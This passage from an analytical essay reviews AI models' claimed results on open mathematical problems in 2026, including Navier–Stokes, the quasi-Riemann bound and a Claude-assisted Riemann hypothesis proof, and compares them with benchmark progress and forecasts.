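Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting to the idea that it might soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had found a counterexample. A proof seemed to him to need a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things. Bloom was also less impressed once he learned this. He thinks the counterexample shows that number theory has much more to offer geometry than people suspected, but it introduces none of the new geometric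 tools that a proof would probably have required. It imports a technique from another field, as Dvir's proof did. Other researchers have already built on it, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

### Navier–Stokes

The model's contribution to the Navier–Stokes result in September is harder to judge, because people were working on the problem at the same time. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's model proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers the same day, showing that certain fluid equations break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, OpenAI's proof also included an outside force, which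 the official statement of the Millennium problem allows.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies the allegations but, according to Smithsonian Magazine, says that rumours prompted it to try the open Millennium problems. In Gowers's terms, even a rumour that a problem is about to be solved is a hint, since it makes a long and expensive search look worthwhile. OpenAI's search used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

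Understanding AI reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. Maynard told NPR that specialists have found it hard to learn anything from OpenAI's proof. The proof is therefore weak evidence either way on whether models form new concepts.

### The release of 6 October

There was less opportunity for hints in OpenAI's next release, because a model had worked through about 4,000 problems, nearly always as a single agent answering a single prompt. According to thezvi (2026), the model was instructed in the prompt to resolve the problem even if it was open.

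Published counts of the results differ. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* gives OpenAI's own figures of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719. Understanding AI's figure of 706 results matches neither count. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or just under 6% of the problems tried, compared with 9% if all 372 groups are counted.

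Four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, but nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had repaired another 14 proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for new mathematics.

They estimate the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent between $0.4 million and $4 million on the whole list, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each group of results. The upper end is close to what Astra's solutions to Bloom's Erdős problems cost.

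Gowers's relief in May had depended on the distinction between a counterexample and a proof. Only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, are counterexamples, and most of the rest prove general statements. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Another result lowers the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers from about n^2.37 to n^2.25, though nobody has found a practical case where the new method is faster.

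A model may have found a new way to settle a version of a question that goes back to David Hilbert. Could a computer program decide, for every equation of the same sort as y² = x³ − 2, whether it has a solution? Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The same question about fractions stayed open because the obvious way to settle it was to describe the whole numbers inside the fractions using equations, and nobody could do that. The model wrote a 62-page proof that no program can do it for fractions either, and the proof avoids that step. It depends on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If the proof holds, its strategy is new even if every part of it is old.

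### Quasi-Riemann

The most famous result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of the plane, between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis, and the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region at the strip's edge, which narrows with height. OpenAI's model proved that there are no zeros beyond 7/8 and so, because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, none below 1/8.

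One can then predict the number of primes below x with an error of at most about x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, so the error there is at most around 10²¹. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce it to around 10¹².

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that the result would have won a person "an instant Fields Medal", as Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. The experts who studied the proof mostly found familiar ideas, though a result can deserve a Fields Medal without containing a new concept. Leech and colleagues note that the 199-page paper proves a new sieve (a method for estimating how many numbers survive a filter such as "not divisible by any small prime"), but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the proof uses many things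 people had toyed with, but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

This proof recombines existing ideas, but in a way that no person had managed. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. The result is also one of the few from October that did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it is weaker evidence of what a single prompt can do.

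### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof with Claude came six weeks later. In August, Anthropic had a research version of Claude try the hypothesis. The model failed to prove it but improved a known lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. Alpöge's timeline of the successful attempt runs from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, to 16 November, and starts with a determinant that thezvi attributes to OpenAI.

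His starting point was a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. It proves a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting, where the task is to count the solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1 when only remainders modulo a prime p matter. One expects about p solutions, and the aim is to show that the true number is never far off. In outline:

1. Construct a polynomial that is not zero everywhere but is zero at every solution, with high multiplicity. For example, (x − 3)² is zero at 3 with multiplicity 2.
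2. A polynomial's zeros, counted with multiplicity, cannot outnumber its degree. The number of solutions is therefore at most the degree divided by the multiplicity.
3. A higher multiplicity M requires a higher degree. After working out the best polynomial for each M, one finds that the error is at most about M + p/M, leaving out constants.

For p = 10,007, a multiplicity M of 10 or 1,000 gives an error of about 1,010, while M = 100 gives about 200. The best choice is M ≈ √p. The error is then about √p, which matches the Riemann hypothesis in this setting.

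Stepanov's method gets its high multiplicities from calculus, since a polynomial has a multiple zero wherever it and its derivative are both zero. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge instead uses theta functions, such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, in which the exponents are the squares. These functions have unusual symmetries, and a theta lift uses a theta function to convert one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. One can then lift the result again and repeat the process. In Alpöge's account, each lift acts like one unit of multiplicity.

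Alpöge credits Claude with the next step, deciding that the chain should be √X lifts long for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X. For primes up to a million, that means a thousand lifts, and the chain grows without limit as X does. He expected this line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he also asked what else the length could be. The choice may have seemed natural to him because the best multiplicity in Stepanov's method is also a square root.

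Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a guide to the argument. A central idea in the guide, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with limits on their size. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so proving that it is smaller proves that it is zero. Divisibility plays the role that multiplicity plays for polynomials.

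*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the argument as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate is an upper bound on certain sums over primes, valid across long stretches of numbers. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the centre line would push the sums above that bound somewhere, so no such zero exists. Symmetry then excludes zeros to the left. Any new ideas are therefore likely to be in the estimate. Besides theta lifts, it uses Galois representations and Galois cohomology, both well-established subjects.

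Alpöge says he brought Claude to the right problem. He had a simple setting that combined two quite different ideas, and he guided the work to a similar situation, after which Claude "began to leave me in awe". He says there were dozens of moments like the one about the chain. This proof therefore had expert guidance over a long period, unlike most of the October results. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine draws this contrast, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

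But Alpöge's account is uncertain evidence about who thought of what. He based his description of Claude's parts on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense", Hindustan Times reports. He also works for the company that makes Claude.

Other mathematicians have been cautious about whether the proof contains new concepts. Keating's first impression was that it used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests that it recombines existing ideas on an enormous scale. Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the proof is theory building and how much is existing technique. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the proof, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

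Nobody seriously doubts the result. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled all 175,187 files of the Lean proof and ran it through two independent checkers without an error. Its length has made its novelty hard to judge. Alpöge withheld Claude's explanation in ordinary language because it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

This obstacle is shrinking quickly. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, his colleagues and Claude had cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, so most of its original length was unrelated to the depth of the argument. Two reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, have also appeared, though AI did much of the writing and no independent person has reviewed them in full. Rubinstein's guide, a working draft, still takes thirteen statements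 as given.

The shorter version should make it possible to look directly for new concepts. Lean accepts a concept only if it has been defined, so anything new in the proof must appear among its definitions or be built from them. Rubinstein has already listed the published results that the proof uses, and a specialist could similarly check which definitions have no counterpart in the literature. Many of these will be technical conveniences, and recognising an important one will take judgement.

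For now, the chain of √X theta lifts is the best candidate for a technique with no precursor, one of the things Litt said would change his mind about models. Other researchers have begun to reuse the method. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, assuming three outside results. Litt's test was to wait five years and count such uses.

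### Saturation and contributions in order

The table sets the benchmark results beside the contributions to open problems.

| Date | Benchmarks | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GSM8K saturated | |
| 2024 | MATH saturated | |
| 2025 | Gold-medal score at the IMO | Some lesser-known Erdős problems |
| Spring 2026 | 38% on the uncorrected Tier 4 | First of Epoch AI's own open problems |
| May 2026 | | Unit distances, by import from number theory |
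| June 2026 | 88% on the corrected Tier 4 | |
| July 2026 | | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI's ten results, and Claude's bound on zeta zeros |
| September 2026 | Tier 4 saturated | Navier–Stokes |
| October 2026 | | 372 groups of results, including quasi-Riemann |
| November 2026 | | Riemann hypothesis |

Models saturated MATH well over a year before the unit distance proof and earned gold-medal scores at the Olympiad ten months before it. Results on these easier tests therefore gave some warning of the proof, but Tier 4 results gave none, because models saturated it only afterwards.

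The 38% score on record in May understates what models could do then, partly because so many of the questions were faulty. An unreleased OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, and OpenAI has not published the model's Tier 4 score. The model may have been closer to saturating the test than the public scores suggest.

Differences in working time also complicate the comparison, because a model that falls short of full marks on a benchmark can prove something new when allowed to work longer. An OpenAI researcher whom Willison quoted in 2025 said that o1 thought for seconds, a later system for minutes, and the one that won Olympiad gold for hours. Epoch allowed a million tokens for each Tier 4 question, whereas Leech and colleagues estimate that an October result took between one million and 20 million.

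The contributions came in roughly the order we would expect if they lay on a single scale of difficulty. Obscure problems came first, then a famous counterexample, then general proofs, and finally a proof that many people had thought would need new theory. In January Litt still put the models at "about the level of a contest problem", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In May he checked the unit distance proof and called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. But companies decide what to announce and when, so the models may have gained these abilities earlier and in a different order than the announcements suggest.

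### What forecasters expected

Almost everybody expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven for much longer. About five weeks before the proof, Terence Tao suggested 2050 and thought the problem needed something beyond current AI. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 a week before it appeared. Claude itself gave a 0.05% chance when asked how likely a proof was within 40 days. Litt lost a $200 bet, made at even odds in December 2024, that there would be no proof by the end of 2026.

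Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. One surprise doesn't refute that forecast, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But the other forecasts also underestimated progress, as did those for FrontierMath and the forum commenter's estimate of six to nine years until the first real contributions.

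According to thezvi, the market price of a bet that somebody will settle whether P equals NP before 2028 has since risen from 5% to over 50% within about a week. The question is, roughly, whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Thezvi considers the rise an overreaction.

Part of the error came from an assumption about mathematics rather than AI. In March Tao had said people prized the Riemann hypothesis because proving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. Making such a connection is import, which a model did two months later with the unit distance problem. The Riemann proof links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, which looks more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics, though specialists may yet find both. People might also have reached a proof before 2050. On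 the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, but within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

In May, Gowers bet that progress was not about to stall, and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss afterwards as easier than expected. In a footnote he added the forecast, still unresolved, that AI would probably soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions as well.
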